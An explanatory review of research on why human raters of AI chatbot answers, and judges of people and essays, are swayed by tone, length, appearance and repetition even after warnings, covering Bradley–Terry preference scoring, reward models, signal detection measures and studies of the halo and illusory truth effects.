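# Impressions that mislead human raters of AI even when they know better

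## What it means to know better and still be misled

Developers of AI chatbots rely on people to tell good answers from bad ones. Raters, who may be paid annotators, experts or ordinary users, score a model's answer or pick the better of two. Developers use these ratings to train the next model and evaluate the current one. Raters also respond to features that do not make an answer true or useful, such as assertive wording, friendliness, flattery, length and layout. It is unclear whether knowing about these influences weakens them, and the evidence differs for each one.

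Suppose someone asks a chatbot at what temperature water boils on the summit of Mount Everest, where the true figure is roughly 70 °C. One reply states flatly that water boils there at 85 °C. Another says "probably around 85 °C" and adds that this may be off. A rater has to score both replies for accuracy. Her instructions warn that a confident tone is no evidence of a correct answer, and she agrees. If she still gives the flat reply the higher score, she has relied on an impression, which is a judgment of one quality (here, truth) based on another (here, tone). A persistent impression is one that still affects a rater's judgments after she has learned that it misleads.

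### From ratings to training

A single rater's lean towards a confident tone would matter little if it stayed with her. Training carries it further. Developers collect preference data, which are records of which of two or more outputs raters chose, and turn the choices into scores with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

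Here r_A and r_B are the scores of answers A and B, and only the gap between them counts. Equal scores give each answer an even chance. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. (Some public rankings of chatbots add a term for style to the formula.)

Developers then train a reward model, a neural network that gives an answer to a question a score r. They adjust the network until the formula assigns high probability to the choices that raters made. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the chatbot writes new answers and the reward model scores them, so no person needs to look at most of them. A training algorithm then shifts the chatbot towards answers that score well, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

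If 60 out of 100 raters prefer the flat reply of the two about Everest, the formula gives a gap in reward of about 0.4. Both replies make the same error, so the whole gap is due to tone. A reward model that learns this pattern will also apply it to questions about medicine and tax.

Adding more raters does not solve this. Pooling judgments is a good way to remove random error, as MacCoun (1998) explains in *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*, but a group decision can amplify a bias that most members share. For example, if each of five independent raters has a 60% chance of preferring the flat reply, and the project keeps only the majority verdict, the flat reply wins 68% of the time.

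### Telling the rater, and what may change

Raters can "know better" in different ways. They may have received a general warning that a bias exists or that a system has a certain fault, such as the note about confident tone, without being told which answers are affected. They may have received an item-level correction, for example that a particular reply is wrong and the correct boiling point is about 70 °C. Or they may have had means of checking the answer themselves, such as time, expertise, tools or sources like a table of boiling points by altitude.

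A rater's mistake means something different in each case. If she is fooled after a general warning, she may not know the boiling point, and then tone is one of the few clues she has. If she has just read the correct figure and still scores the flat reply as more accurate, her mistake can't be due to ignorance. If she is fooled with a table at hand, she most likely never opened it.

A warning can change a rater's opinion of the system ("chatbots make things up"), her judgment of the answer in front of her, or what she later chooses, approves, passes on or relies on. It can change one of these without changing the others.

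In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) found that people's behaviour did not always follow their judgments of accuracy. They had GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, write three answers to each of 54 general-knowledge questions, one true, one subtly fabricated and one glaringly fabricated. Each of 419 participants in the United States read 18 answers, six of each kind. For about half the participants, every answer carried a notice, modelled on ChatGPT's own, that responses may contain inaccurate information. Those participants rated both kinds of false answer as less accurate than the others did, while their ratings of true answers did not differ significantly. They also pressed "dislike" more often, but their use of "like" and "share" hardly changed.

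The researchers copied the like and dislike buttons from ChatGPT, whose developer uses such clicks to improve its models, so a warning that doesn't change people's likes doesn't change that training feedback either. Participants could press the buttons before they rated accuracy, because a question about accuracy can itself alter how people engage with a text. This makes the finding weaker evidence about annotators whose job is to judge accuracy, since they have it in mind from the start. The warning also added little to people's accuracy ratings, because they could already rank the answers in the right order without it. On a measure of effect size that runs from 0 to 1, the difference between true and false answers reached 0.59, and the warning's effect on that difference reached 0.01.

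### Mental contamination

In *Mental Contamination and Mental Correction* (1994), the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke offered an account of why someone who accepts a warning might fail to act on it. They use "mental contamination" for cases in which a person ends up with a judgment, emotion or behaviour she does not want, because of mental processing that is unconscious or beyond her control. A rater's judgment is contaminated in this sense if she agrees that confident prose deserves no extra marks for accuracy but awards them anyway. If she thinks it does deserve them, she is mistaken but not contaminated, because she is judging as she wants to.

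Kenyon and Beaulac (2014), in *Critical Thinking Education and Debiasing*, summarise what correction requires on this account. The person must be aware of the unwanted process, want to correct it, know in which direction and how far it has moved her judgment, and have enough control and mental resources to adjust. A general warning about tone helps a rater with awareness and gives her the direction, but it doesn't tell her whether tone affected her verdict on a particular answer, or by how many points.

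It is hard to tell whether a bias has affected your own judgment. *Mental Contamination and the Debiasing Problem* (2002), a chapter that updates the 1994 account, describes a law partner, Ms Green, who interviews a young African-American attorney, finds him arrogant and argues against hiring him. She wonders whether his race influenced her. She cannot find out by introspection, because people have access to the final impression but not to the process that produced it.

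In *Misplaced Intuitions in Interventions to Reduce Attractiveness-Based Discrimination*, Axt, Yang and Deshpande (2022) asked 6,292 people to accept or reject applicants to an imaginary honour society. Each of the 64 profiles had two grade averages, an interview score, a recommendation and a photograph. On average, participants held good-looking applicants to a more lenient standard, yet 83% in one sample and 77% in the other reported that they had treated everyone equally. The average bias was modest, so some of those reports were no doubt true. Even larger majorities, 94% and 86%, had wanted to be fair, so a lack of motivation is unlikely to explain the bias.

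MacCoun reviews an older experiment that supports the same conclusion. People tend to rate a study more favourably when its results suit their views. Asking them to imagine how they would have rated the same study with the opposite result removed this tendency, while telling them to be unbiased did not. A rater could do something similar with tone by imagining the 85 °C claim in hesitant wording before she scores it. Kenyon and Beaulac regard this kind of exercise as the most effective remedy in the literature, but doubt that many people will do it alone and unprompted.

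Raters who know about a bias may still correct for it by the wrong amount. Econlib (2010), an economics website, reproduces Wilson and Brekke's survey of experiments in which researchers had alerted people to a biasing influence. Awareness eliminated the bias in some experiments, but in others people adjusted too little, too much or not at all. The overcorrection appeared in studies of priming. People who have had kindness on their minds usually rate a stranger as kinder than they otherwise would. Once they realise that something arbitrary prompted the thought, they often rate the stranger as less kind than they would have without it. A rater who overcorrected for tone would mark the flat Everest reply below the hesitant one, and a reward model trained on her choices would still reward tone, in this case hesitancy.

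People can be misled by a source even when they have been told how reliable it is. In *How does explicit reliability guide choices?*, Ota, Ciston and colleagues (2026) showed participants six squares, red or blue, each representing one source's guess at the correct colour, with the source's reliability printed above it. A source marked 50% is no better than a coin toss, so its guess should be given no weight, and the researchers explained this carefully. Participants still leaned towards its colour. The fitted models suggest that they treated such sources as 54% to 62% reliable, depending on the experiment. In the first experiment, a square from a 50% source had about a quarter as much influence on choices as one from a 65% source.

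Participants could partly report this pull but were still influenced by it. The harm was limited, since people who relied more on worthless sources chose the right colour less often in only one of the five experiments. Each group had only 23 to 32 people, and the percentages depend on a modelling assumption about how people turn evidence into choices. The task also used coloured squares, which are very different from prose. The experiments do establish that labelling a source, in effect, as one to ignore does not eliminate its influence.

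Kenyon and Beaulac conclude from results like these that teaching people about biases does not reliably rid them of those biases. A person can know that people in general have a bias, and even that she is prone to it, and still believe that she is free of it on this occasion. If she asks herself whether she is being fair, the same bias may just affect her answer and leave her more confident. But in a more recent study, *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, Bishop et al. (2026) report that a college course reduced some decision-making biases by more than 0.8 of a standard deviation, a large effect, and that the improvement lasted at least 16 months.

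These positions may conflict less than they seem to. The course dealt with biases that violate accepted principles of reasoning, and Wilson and Brekke treated failures to know or apply such rules as separate from contamination. A class can teach people a rule they don't know, but a rater who agrees that tone proves nothing already knows the rule.

### Strictness and discernment

Even when a warning changes ratings, it may not improve them. Suppose raters accept 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, and after a general warning they accept 70% of right answers and 29% of wrong ones. Their false positive rate, the share of wrong answers they accept, has fallen by eleven points, but they also reject more right answers. Someone who looks only at the false positive rate will miss this and call the warning a success.

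Signal detection theory, a psychological theory of how people tell two kinds of stimulus apart, separates the two effects. Its measure of discernment, or sensitivity, is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of right answers accepted, F is the share of wrong answers accepted, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the mean. *The Application of Signal Detection Theory to Acceptability Judgments* works through the same starting figures, for which z(0.80) is 0.842 and z(0.40) is −0.253, giving a d′ of 1.095. After the warning, d′ is 0.524 + 0.553, or about 1.08. A second measure, the criterion c, is minus half the sum of the two z-scores, and it rises as raters become stricter.

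| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 80% | 70% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 40% | 29% |
| Discernment (d′) | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Strictness (c) | −0.29 | 0.01 |
| Correct verdicts, if half the answers are right | 70% | 70.5% |

The raters have moved their threshold. They tell right from wrong no better than before.

Pairwise comparisons don't show such a shift, so raters can become stricter about everything they read and still produce the same preference data. If the warning lowers r_A and r_B by the same amount, the difference between them doesn't change, and neither does the probability in the Bradley–Terry formula.

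In these terms, a rater biased towards assertive answers sets a lower threshold for flat statements than for hesitant ones. A remedy can narrow that gap without improving discernment, or improve discernment without narrowing the gap. Axt and colleagues found both results when they tested six remedies on their honour-society task. Participants who rehearsed an if-then plan to ignore applicants' faces showed less favouritism but were no better at picking out the qualified ones. A forced four-second delay reduced errors overall but did not reduce favouritism towards good-looking applicants. A short lesson on confirmation bias, a warning that researchers would review participants' performance, a written commitment to criteria and a charitable reward for accuracy had no reliable effect on favouritism or discernment. When the researchers asked 902 other people to predict which remedies would work,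 fewer than 1% identified the two that did.

The choice of measure can hide the distinction. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) compares ways of getting people to use a language model's advice appropriately, and scores them by how often people follow good advice divided by how often they follow bad advice. In the worked example, that ratio rises from 2.0 to 2.4 with no gain in d′, so a higher ratio can come from strictness alone. The experiment's best result does not depend on this problem, because a disclaimer about relying on the model made people both less likely to follow bad advice and less likely to neglect good advice. Highlighting uncertain passages or leaving the answer implicit made people follow bad advice less often. They also tended to follow good advice less often, though that drop was not statistically significant.

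The warning in Nahar and colleagues' experiment also seems to have improved discernment, because it lowered ratings of false answers more than ratings of true ones. General warnings can therefore do more than make people suspicious.

Strictness is sometimes appropriate. MacCoun gives the threshold that decision theory recommends, which is to accept a claim when its probability exceeds u(FP)/(u(FN) + u(FP)), where u(FP) is how bad it is to accept a falsehood and u(FN) is how bad it is to reject a truth. If accepting a wrong drug dose does four times as much harm as rejecting a correct one, raters should accept only answers they are at least 80% sure of. For film trivia, 50% may be enough. A warning that raises the threshold for doses is then useful even if d′ is unchanged.

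### When an influence is not an error

Raters are sometimes right to let the form of a reply influence their judgment. MacCoun says one standard way to demonstrate bias is to show that people give a cue more weight than it deserves, for instance more than its power to predict the truth justifies. By that test, favoring longer replies is not necessarily a bias. One reply about renewing a passport may be longer than another because it includes the fee and the list of documents. If the longer of two replies to such questions is better 65% of the time, a rater who has ten seconds and leans towards the longer one is using the evidence she has. Ignoring length entirely would also be an error, which MacCoun would call neglect of a good cue.

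Tone can carry information in the same way. If a chatbot hedges mostly on questions it tends to get wrong, its confident answers are more likely to be right. How much a rater should rely on tone depends on what else she knows. The confident tone of the Everest reply may be useful evidence before she has looked anything up, but once she has read that water boils there at about 70 °C, it no longer is, and any points she still awards for it are a mistake.

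## Warned and trained judges of people and essays

Much of the research on warning raters concerns people who judge other people. Someone who likes a teacher or a job applicant tends to rate that person's separate qualities more highly. The psychologist Edward Thorndike, who named this the halo effect in 1920, believed that raters cannot keep their general feeling about a person out of their ratings of particular traits.

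A more innocent explanation of the halo effect is that people are filling gaps in what they know. A student who likes a teacher but has never seen him mark an essay may guess, perhaps sensibly, that he marks fairly. The effect is more troubling if it also changes how she rates things she can see and hear for herself, such as his face or his accent. In *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) tested whether it does.

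### One lecturer, two interviews

They filmed a Belgian lecturer, a native French speaker with a fairly strong accent, answering the same questions about teaching in two interviews of about seven minutes each. In the warm version, he welcomed discussion and assigned papers that his students seemed to like. In the cold version, he allowed little discussion and gave weekly multiple-choice quizzes because he did not trust students to do the reading. Of 118 University of Michigan students, half watched each version. They then rated how much they would like him as a teacher and how appealing or irritating they found his appearance, mannerisms and accent.

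On an eight-point scale, students' liking for him averaged 5.48 after the warm interview and 3.18 after the cold one. Most students who saw the warm version found his looks and mannerisms appealing, and most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The warm group was split about evenly on his accent, but an overwhelming majority of the cold group disliked it.

The lecturer may have smiled more when he was playing the warm teacher, so the researchers showed the films without sound to 34 other students. Their ratings of his appearance and mannerisms barely differed between the two versions, so what he said must have changed how he looked to the original group. The result for his accent is less secure, because a silent film can't rule out that he softened it in the warm interview.

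The researchers asked 34 of the original students whether their liking for the lecturer had affected their ratings of his appearance, mannerisms and accent. Most said it had not. They asked another 56 whether these features had affected how much they liked him. Students who had seen the cold interview tended to say that the features had made them like him less. They had cause and effect reversed, because the researchers had changed how likeable he was and not how he looked. These students may have been partly right if they would have found him unattractive anyway, but then those who saw the warm interview were wrong to believe that his looks had made no difference to them.

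Afterwards, the researchers asked students whether they were sure of their denial. Most stuck to it, some heatedly. "Before he even began talking, I made my judgment about his appearance," one insisted. When the researchers explained the halo effect, the students took it calmly, probably because each assumed it applied to the others.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that the effect seems to depend on people being unaware of it. If raters could judge an accent independently of the speaker's friendliness, they would surely do so. But nobody in the experiment received a warning before rating, so a warning might still have eliminated the effect.

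### Warning people before they rate

Wetzel, Wilson and Kort found in *The Halo Effect Revisited: Forewarned Is Not Forearmed* (1981) that warning people about the halo effect did not protect them from it.

Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and forearmed*, pooled experiments in which people learned that someone was about to try to persuade them. Such warnings can strengthen resistance. But on topics that mattered less to them, people moved towards the persuader's position before hearing the appeal, presumably because agreeing early made them feel less gullible. People who expect a sales pitch can also prepare counter-arguments, which they can't do for a friendly manner because it contains no argument to rebut.

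In *Reducing Physical-attractiveness bias in hiring decisions*, Rohner, Waldén and colleagues (2013) asked 60 people in Sweden to assess 16 applicants for a programming job, using short CVs with photographs, half of attractive people and half of unattractive people. They swapped the two sets of photographs between participants so that the attractive and unattractive applicants were equally qualified. Before the task, they gave 30 of the participants a note warning that people tend to favour attractive applicants over equally qualified unattractive ones, and telling them to ignore attractiveness.

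There was no time limit, and the note was hard to miss. Ten other people read it, and all of them recognised the instruction in a surprise memory test. The warned participants still rated attractive applicants more favourably. But with 30 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a large reduction in bias, of about 0.7 of a standard deviation.

Axt, Casola and Nosek (2019), in *Reducing Social Judgment Biases May Require Identifying the Potential Source of Bias*, ran seven studies with the honour-society task on more than 7,000 people, enough to detect a small effect. The applicants differed in attractiveness and in whether they shared a group with the participant. Asking participants to avoid favouring applicants on one of these grounds reduced that bias slightly, an effect equivalent to a correlation of 0.095. The bias that was not mentioned hardly changed (0.006).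 Asking people to avoid many biases at once, or alerting them to bias without naming a kind, did not consistently reduce bias.

These results are compatible with the Swedish one. A correlation of 0.095 corresponds to about 0.19 of a standard deviation, and it takes more than 400 people per group to detect an effect of that size reliably. A warning that names a bias probably helps, but too little to detect among 60 people. If the same pattern holds for AI raters, warning them about confident tone will do little to reduce the influence of length on their ratings.

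Rohner and colleagues had more success in a second experiment, using statements about wanting to respond without prejudice. Participants who only read the statements still favoured attractive applicants, but those who rated how well each one described them showed much less bias. The idea was that people who have just described themselves as unprejudiced will want to act that way. This may not work for every kind of commitment, since the written one Axt, Yang and Deshpande tried did not reliably help.

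### Faces and verdicts

A warning can fail because people don't believe it, or because they believe it but the impression still influences them. *Can we reduce facial biases?* (Jaeger, Todorov and colleagues, 2020) measured both beliefs and decisions, which makes it easier to distinguish these two explanations.

Participants acted as judges in ten invented small-claims cases. Each file contained a summary of about 130 words, limited evidence from both sides, and photographs of the plaintiff and the defendant. One of the two men looked trustworthy and the other did not. The researchers had altered the photographs to exaggerate this difference, and they matched faces to cases at random. In a first test, 325 participants found untrustworthy-looking defendants guilty 56.7% of the time and trustworthy-looking defendants guilty 48.6% of the time.

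The researchers then tried to educate people out of this in an experiment with 979 participants. One group read a text of about 300 words explaining that people judge character from faces very quickly, that these judgments are often inaccurate, and that relying on them leads to unfair treatment. Another group read the same text after trying to pick out the convicted criminal in ten pairs of faces. The researchers told everyone in this group that they had got only four right, no better than chance. A control group read about the geography of Scotland. Participants had to answer three comprehension questions correctly before starting the cases.

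| | Belief that faces reveal personality (1 to 7) | Extra guilty verdicts for untrustworthy-looking defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Control group | 3.80 | 7.8 points |
| Text | 3.59 | 11.3 points |
| Face test and text | 3.50 | 6.7 points |

Both treatments weakened the belief slightly, but neither detectably changed the bias in verdicts. The differences in the last column could easily be due to chance.

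These people may not have known better. They understood the text well enough to pass the questions, but their beliefs had shifted by only about a fifth of a standard deviation. Beliefs did seem to matter, because people who were more convinced that faces reveal personality also relied on faces more, with a correlation of 0.20. But even if that link is entirely causal, such a small shift in belief would change people's reliance on faces by only about 0.04 of a standard deviation, which is too little for an experiment of this size to detect.

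The estimates are also imprecise. For the group that took the face test, the 95% confidence interval runs from an almost complete removal of the bias to an increase of about 60%. For the group that only read the text, it excludes a reduction of more than about 40%. Jaeger and colleagues also ran a Bayesian analysis, which favoured "no difference" by factors of 6.5 and 10.7, but the alternative hypothesis allowed for quite large effects. The experiment is good evidence that a short text does not greatly reduce the bias, but weaker evidence about people whom a text has convinced.

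In another experiment, with 975 people, some participants gave a first verdict on the written case alone, then saw the photographs and could revise it. The researchers expected most first verdicts to stand, and about 90% did. But participants revised 15.4% of the verdicts that conflicted with the impression the face gave, and only 3.1% of those that agreed with it. As a result, the rate of guilty verdicts was 18.4 points higher for untrustworthy-looking defendants than for trustworthy-looking ones, compared with a gap of 5.4 points among people who had seen everything at once.

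Making participants think for at least 30 seconds before their first verdict barely helped, leaving a gap of 16.8 points. Both groups were also more confident in their final verdicts than the control group. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that participants may have given the photographs more weight because they were the only new information on the second screen. A project that collects a first judgment without the misleading feature should probably keep it rather than invite raters to revise it.

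Practice with counterexamples has worked better than explanation. In *Reducing Facial Stereotype Bias in Consequential Social Judgments*, Hong et al. (2023) told participants they were taking a memory test and showed them 20 men's faces, each with a sentence about how the man had behaved. In 80% of cases the behaviour contradicted the impression the face gave. A trustworthy-looking man might have taken a bribe, and an untrustworthy-looking one might have volunteered at a homeless shelter. A control group saw the same faces with names instead. Participants then rated photographs of 400 men convicted of murder in Florida, half of them on death row and half serving life sentences.

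In the control group, men rated less trustworthy were more likely to be on death row. In the trained group, this link was no longer detectable. Other participants rated the men's attractiveness, and training had no effect on the link between those ratings and the men's sentences, so it had not simply made people stop looking at faces. In the second experiment, participants recommended sentences. The trained group's recommendations still matched the real sentences to some extent, but less closely than the control group's. Training also reduced the influence of faces on verdicts when participants had realistic evidence about the case.

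Hong et al. did not preregister these experiments, used only white men's faces and tested people straight after the training. Most of the training examples paired an honest-looking face with bad behaviour or the reverse, which may have taught some participants the opposite stereotype, to distrust honest-looking men. If others kept their old stereotype, the two errors would partly cancel out in the average.

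### When good qualities really go together

Many studies of the halo effect lack such experimental controls. Researchers collect ratings of several qualities, calculate how strongly they correlate, and treat a high correlation as a sign of error. Murphy, Jako and Anhalt (1993) argued in *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* that this is a mistake, because the qualities themselves may be correlated to some extent. They called for a moratorium on using such measures as outcomes in applied research.

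Suppose raters score a chatbot's answers for clarity and accuracy, and the two sets of scores correlate at 0.7. The chatbot may explain things most clearly when it has them right. If the qualities themselves correlate at 0.7, this is true halo and the raters have made no error. If the qualities correlate at only 0.3, the raters have added the extra correlation, which is called illusory halo. We can't tell which is the case from the ratings alone.

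Differences in taste can produce the same pattern. Nisbett and Wilson imagine a football player who likes hearty manners and brawny looks, and a drama student who likes wit and lean looks. If heartiness tends to go with brawn, and wit with leanness, each rater will tend to give high scores for looks to the people they find likeable, even if neither judgment has influenced the other.

Raters also seem rather insensitive to true halo, the actual correlation between the qualities they rate. In the experiment behind *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?* (1988), participants rated sets of videotapes that varied widely in true halo. Only extreme differences reliably changed the correlations between their ratings. The results also suggested that raters exaggerate the correlation only when the true one is small. The correlation in a set of ratings is therefore a poor guide to both the true correlation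 and how much error the raters have added.

The objection does not apply to experiments that change the overall impression while keeping the quality constant. Nisbett and Wilson's students rated the same man's face, Rohner and colleagues swapped the photographs, and Jaeger and colleagues assigned faces to cases at random. It also doesn't apply where each decision has a right answer, as in the honour-society task. It does apply to any training programme whose success is measured by a lower correlation. A halo may be harmless for some purposes, such as ranking essays by overall quality, but it makes the separate scores less useful to a student who wants to know what to improve.

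### Teaching errors and teaching standards

Rater error training is the most direct approach to the halo effect. Trainers describe it along with other common errors, show raters what the resulting scores look like, and tell them to avoid such patterns. *Effects of Rater Training: Creating New Response Sets and Decreasing Accuracy* (Bernardin and Pence, 1980) tested a programme of this kind and found that the trained raters' scores showed less halo but were also less accurate. A rater can follow the advice just by varying the scores she gives each person, which makes them less accurate when someone really is equally good at everything.

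Frame-of-reference training teaches the standard instead. Trainers define each quality and describe what poor, average and excellent performance looks like. Raters then score practice examples, compare their scores with those of experts, and discuss the differences. When Woehr and Huffcutt pooled the research in 1994, they found that this training improved accuracy by about 0.8 of a standard deviation. Roch and colleagues put the gain at about 0.5 in an updated analysis in 2012. (AI annotation projects use a similar exercise, which they call calibration.)

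These studies usually measure accuracy as agreement with expert scores. If the experts share a bias, the training will pass it on to the raters, who will then look more accurate because they share it too.

Roy, Jaeger and colleagues (2024), in *A contest study to reduce attractiveness-based discrimination in social judgment*, avoided this problem by using the honour-society task. Each applicant's grades, interview score and recommendation add up to either 13 or 14 on a common scale, and the right decision is to accept those with 14. They invited colleagues around the world to submit ways to reduce favouritism towards attractive applicants, and tested 30 of these on more than 20,000 people. Each entry could take up to seven minutes. Entries could not alter the task or mention attractiveness, so none warned participants about the specific bias.

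The first round had 11,196 participants. Eleven entries then advanced to a second round with new participants, and the table shows some of those results. Leniency is the difference between the thresholds (c) that participants applied to less attractive and more attractive applicants, so zero means equal treatment.

| Entry | Correct decisions | Discernment (d′) | Leniency towards attractive applicants |
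|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 1.02 | 0.12 |
| Two-Out-of-Three Rule | 80.3% | 1.87 | 0.02 |
| Criteria Reinforcement Exercise | 73.7% | 1.62 | 0.01 |
| Trial-and-Error Feedback | 69.2% | 1.11 | 0.08 |
| WOOP-inspired Video | 68.3% | 1.06 | 0.10 |
| Single-Criterion Exercise | 65.0% | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| Propositional-Statistical Learning | 64.5% | 0.79 | 0.00 |

The two most successful entries, the Two-Out-of-Three Rule and the Criteria Reinforcement Exercise, gave participants criteria or a rule for making decisions. Seven of the original 30 entries taught people how judgments can be biased or gave general advice on being objective. Only one of these, the WOOP-inspired Video, reached the second round, where it did about as well as no intervention. Standard jury instructions had no reliable effect in the first round. Participants who were told they would have to justify their decisions also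 had results close to the control group's.

Together, d′ and c determine the share of wrong acceptances, F, by the formula z(F) = −d′/2 − c. Without any help, participants would accept a less qualified applicant about 34% of the time if he was attractive and 30% if he was not. With the Two-Out-of-Three Rule, the figures are about 15% and 14%. Much of this improvement comes from better discernment, which leaves fewer mistakes that could favour a good-looking applicant.

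The Single-Criterion Exercise reduced discernment among participants who had to work out their own criteria. Propositional-Statistical Learning, which also supplied criteria or a rule, removed the favouritism but left people worse at recognising qualified applicants. Participants who did the Criteria Reinforcement Exercise became stricter and accepted only 39% of applicants, although the instructions asked for about half. This explains why they made fewer correct decisions than their discernment would allow.

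Roy and colleagues found that the effects of the best entries carried over to favouritism based on political affiliation, and to people with hiring experience. But all their experiments used one task, in which the right answer is the sum of four scores, so a good rule for combining the scores nearly gives the answer. Someone rating a chatbot's explanation of inheritance tax has no such rule, and would have to judge each component before adding anything up.

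Sometimes the misleading feature can be removed. Axt and Lai, in *Reducing discrimination*, found that asking people not to favour a group reduced favouritism but not overall errors. Removing information about group membership eliminated the favouritism and reduced errors too. Nisbett and Wilson had drawn a similar lesson for blind review and conflicts of interest. They considered even honest people's assurances that they can judge independently suspect.

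### Handwriting, print and the order of criteria

Essay marking is closer to the work of AI raters because the marker has the whole text in front of her, but she can still be misled. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Landy and Sigall (1974) in which male students gave an essay higher marks if they believed an attractive woman had written it. The difference was especially large when the essay was relatively poor.

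The effect of handwriting is particularly easy to isolate because researchers can present the same words in two forms. Powers and colleagues did this in 1994 by typing handwritten essays and copying typed ones by hand. On average, markers gave the handwritten versions higher scores, whichever form the student had originally used. One likely reason is that spelling and punctuation errors are easier to see in print. Essays also look shorter when typed, and markers may expect typed work to be more polished.

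Powers and colleagues then changed the training so that trainers discussed the effect with markers, had them practice on both handwritten and typed essays, and checked whether they applied the same standard to each. The gap shrank but did not disappear. Russell and Tao reported in 2004 that training markers about the effect could largely eliminate it.

Training of this kind includes a warning, but it also shows markers how far to correct, a condition of Wilson and Brekke's that a warning alone does not meet. A marker who has scored both kinds of essay and seen how her marks compare with the agreed ones has some idea of the size of her error. Markers received the warning and the practice together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to the improvement.

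The order of criteria on a scoring sheet can also affect the halo between them. Eye-tracking research suggests that markers pay most attention to the leftmost criterion and least to the rightmost. In one test, 11 newly trained Korean markers scored the same 30 essays by learners of English for content, organisation, vocabulary and language use. Reversing the order of the criteria made little difference to the halo across the group, but presenting them in random order reduced it.

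True halo can't explain this change, because the essays were the same each time. But the marks may not have become more accurate. Markers who face a different order each time may also make more random mistakes, which would make their scores for the four criteria look more independent even if the markers were no better at telling the criteria apart.

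## Repeated statements that seem true to people who know the facts

An essay marker who wavers between two scores for organisation has no fact to settle the matter, but someone judging a factual claim can often rely on what she already knows. Psychologists have tested whether such knowledge protects people from being swayed by having met the claim before, which is not evidence that it is true.

People rate a statement as truer if they have already come across it, a tendency psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) recounts the first demonstration, by Hasher and colleagues in 1977. College students rated 60 statements in three sessions, two weeks apart. They rated statements that came up repeatedly as truer than those that came up only once, whether the statements were true or false.

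In most later experiments, participants first read a list of statements, often while doing an unrelated task, such as rating how interesting each one is. They then rate the truth of statements in a second list, which mixes the old statements with new ones. The effect is the difference between the average truth ratings of the old and new statements.

Repeating a statement once is enough to make it seem truer, and the effect can last. In *The Trajectory of Truth*, Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021) analysed truth ratings from 567 people and found the effect immediately and after a day, a week and a month. Overall, repeated statements had an average rating of 4.52, compared with 4.14 for new ones. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) showed people trivia statements up to 27 times and found that more repetition made them seem truer.

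### Why repetition feels like truth

The usual explanation is processing fluency, the ease with which a person reads or recalls a statement. Suppose someone reads that lithium is the lightest metal. When she reads the statement again, she takes it in faster. She notices the ease but not its cause, because people are more sensitive to their feelings than to what caused them. The ease then makes her more likely to judge the statement true. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* reviews evidence that other sources of ease have the same effect, such as a colour contrast that makes text easier to read.

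Ease is often a useful cue to truth, like length in the passport example. Coherent arguments are easier to follow than muddled ones, and people who choose their friends and newspapers well encounter true statements more often than false ones. Ease misleads when a statement is repeated for reasons unrelated to its truth, as when an experimenter or an advertiser arranges the repetition.

Another explanation, the referential theory, is that reading the sentence about lithium strengthens the links in memory between the ideas in it, and that people judge a statement to be true when it fits a well-connected set of ideas. This would explain why repeating a claim in different words can also make it more believable. The two explanations are compatible, and few experiments can distinguish between them.

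### Falsehoods that people can correct

*Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (Fazio, Brashier and colleagues, 2015) tested researchers' long-held assumption that repetition makes a claim seem truer only when people cannot judge it for themselves. Under this assumption, reading twice that the Atlantic is the largest ocean on Earth would not sway people who know that the Pacific is larger.

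The researchers measured knowledge in two ways. First, they used norms from other people, counting a false statement as known if at least 60% of an earlier sample had answered correctly. Second, they tested each participant after the ratings by showing the true and false versions of the statements and asking which was correct. They could then look separately at the falsehoods each participant was able to correct.

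Repetition also made statements seem truer to people who knew the facts. Fazio and colleagues call this failure to use stored knowledge "knowledge neglect." The effect can appear even if no one ends up believing the falsehood, because a participant who moves from "definitely false" to "probably false" contributes to it.

To find out how this happens, the researchers used a multinomial model, which breaks an answer down into hidden steps and gives each step a probability. They compared two orders of events. If ease comes first, there is a probability F that the statement feels easy and the person calls it true without consulting her memory. Otherwise she searches her memory and finds the answer with probability K. If she finds nothing, she guesses "true" with probability G. The chance that she calls a false statement true is then:

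P("true") = F + (1 − F)(1 − K)G

If knowledge comes first, ease matters only when the search fails:

P("true") = (1 − K)[F + (1 − F)G]

The ease-first model fitted the answers better. Fazio and colleagues concluded that people sometimes rely on ease even when they have the relevant knowledge.

### Whether ease or knowledge comes first

Shechter and Klauer (2025), in *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect*, dispute this conclusion. One of their objections is that the comparison treated the knowledge-first model as having more freedom than it had. F and G appear in that model only in the combination F + (1 − F)G, so the data cannot determine either of them. For example, F = 0.2 and G = 0.5 give 0.6, as do F = 0.5 and G = 0.2.

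Shechter and Klauer also object to Fazio and colleagues' assumption that K is the same for true and false statements. A person who knows that nocturnal animals sleep during the day will readily confirm a statement that they do. A statement that they sleep at night is a poorer prompt for that memory, and she also has to notice the contradiction. Shechter and Klauer allowed K to be lower for false statements, fixed the technical problem and reanalysed seven data sets, including those of Fazio and colleagues, but neither model was clearly better.

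An invented example shows why the older data could not settle the matter. Suppose that G is 0.5 and that repetition raises F from 0.1 to 0.3. The original formulas then predict these shares of "true" answers, before and after repetition:

| Statement | Knowledge first | Ease first |
|---|---|---|
| True and well known (K = 0.9) | 95.5% → 96.5% | 95.5% → 96.5% |
| False and little known (K = 0.2) | 44% → 52% | 46% → 58% |
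| False and well known (K = 0.9) | 5.5% → 6.5% | 14.5% → 33.5% |

The two models make the same prediction for true statements and only slightly different ones for obscure falsehoods. They differ most on falsehoods that people know very well to be false. Repetition should make many more people accept these if ease comes first, but should make almost no difference if knowledge does.

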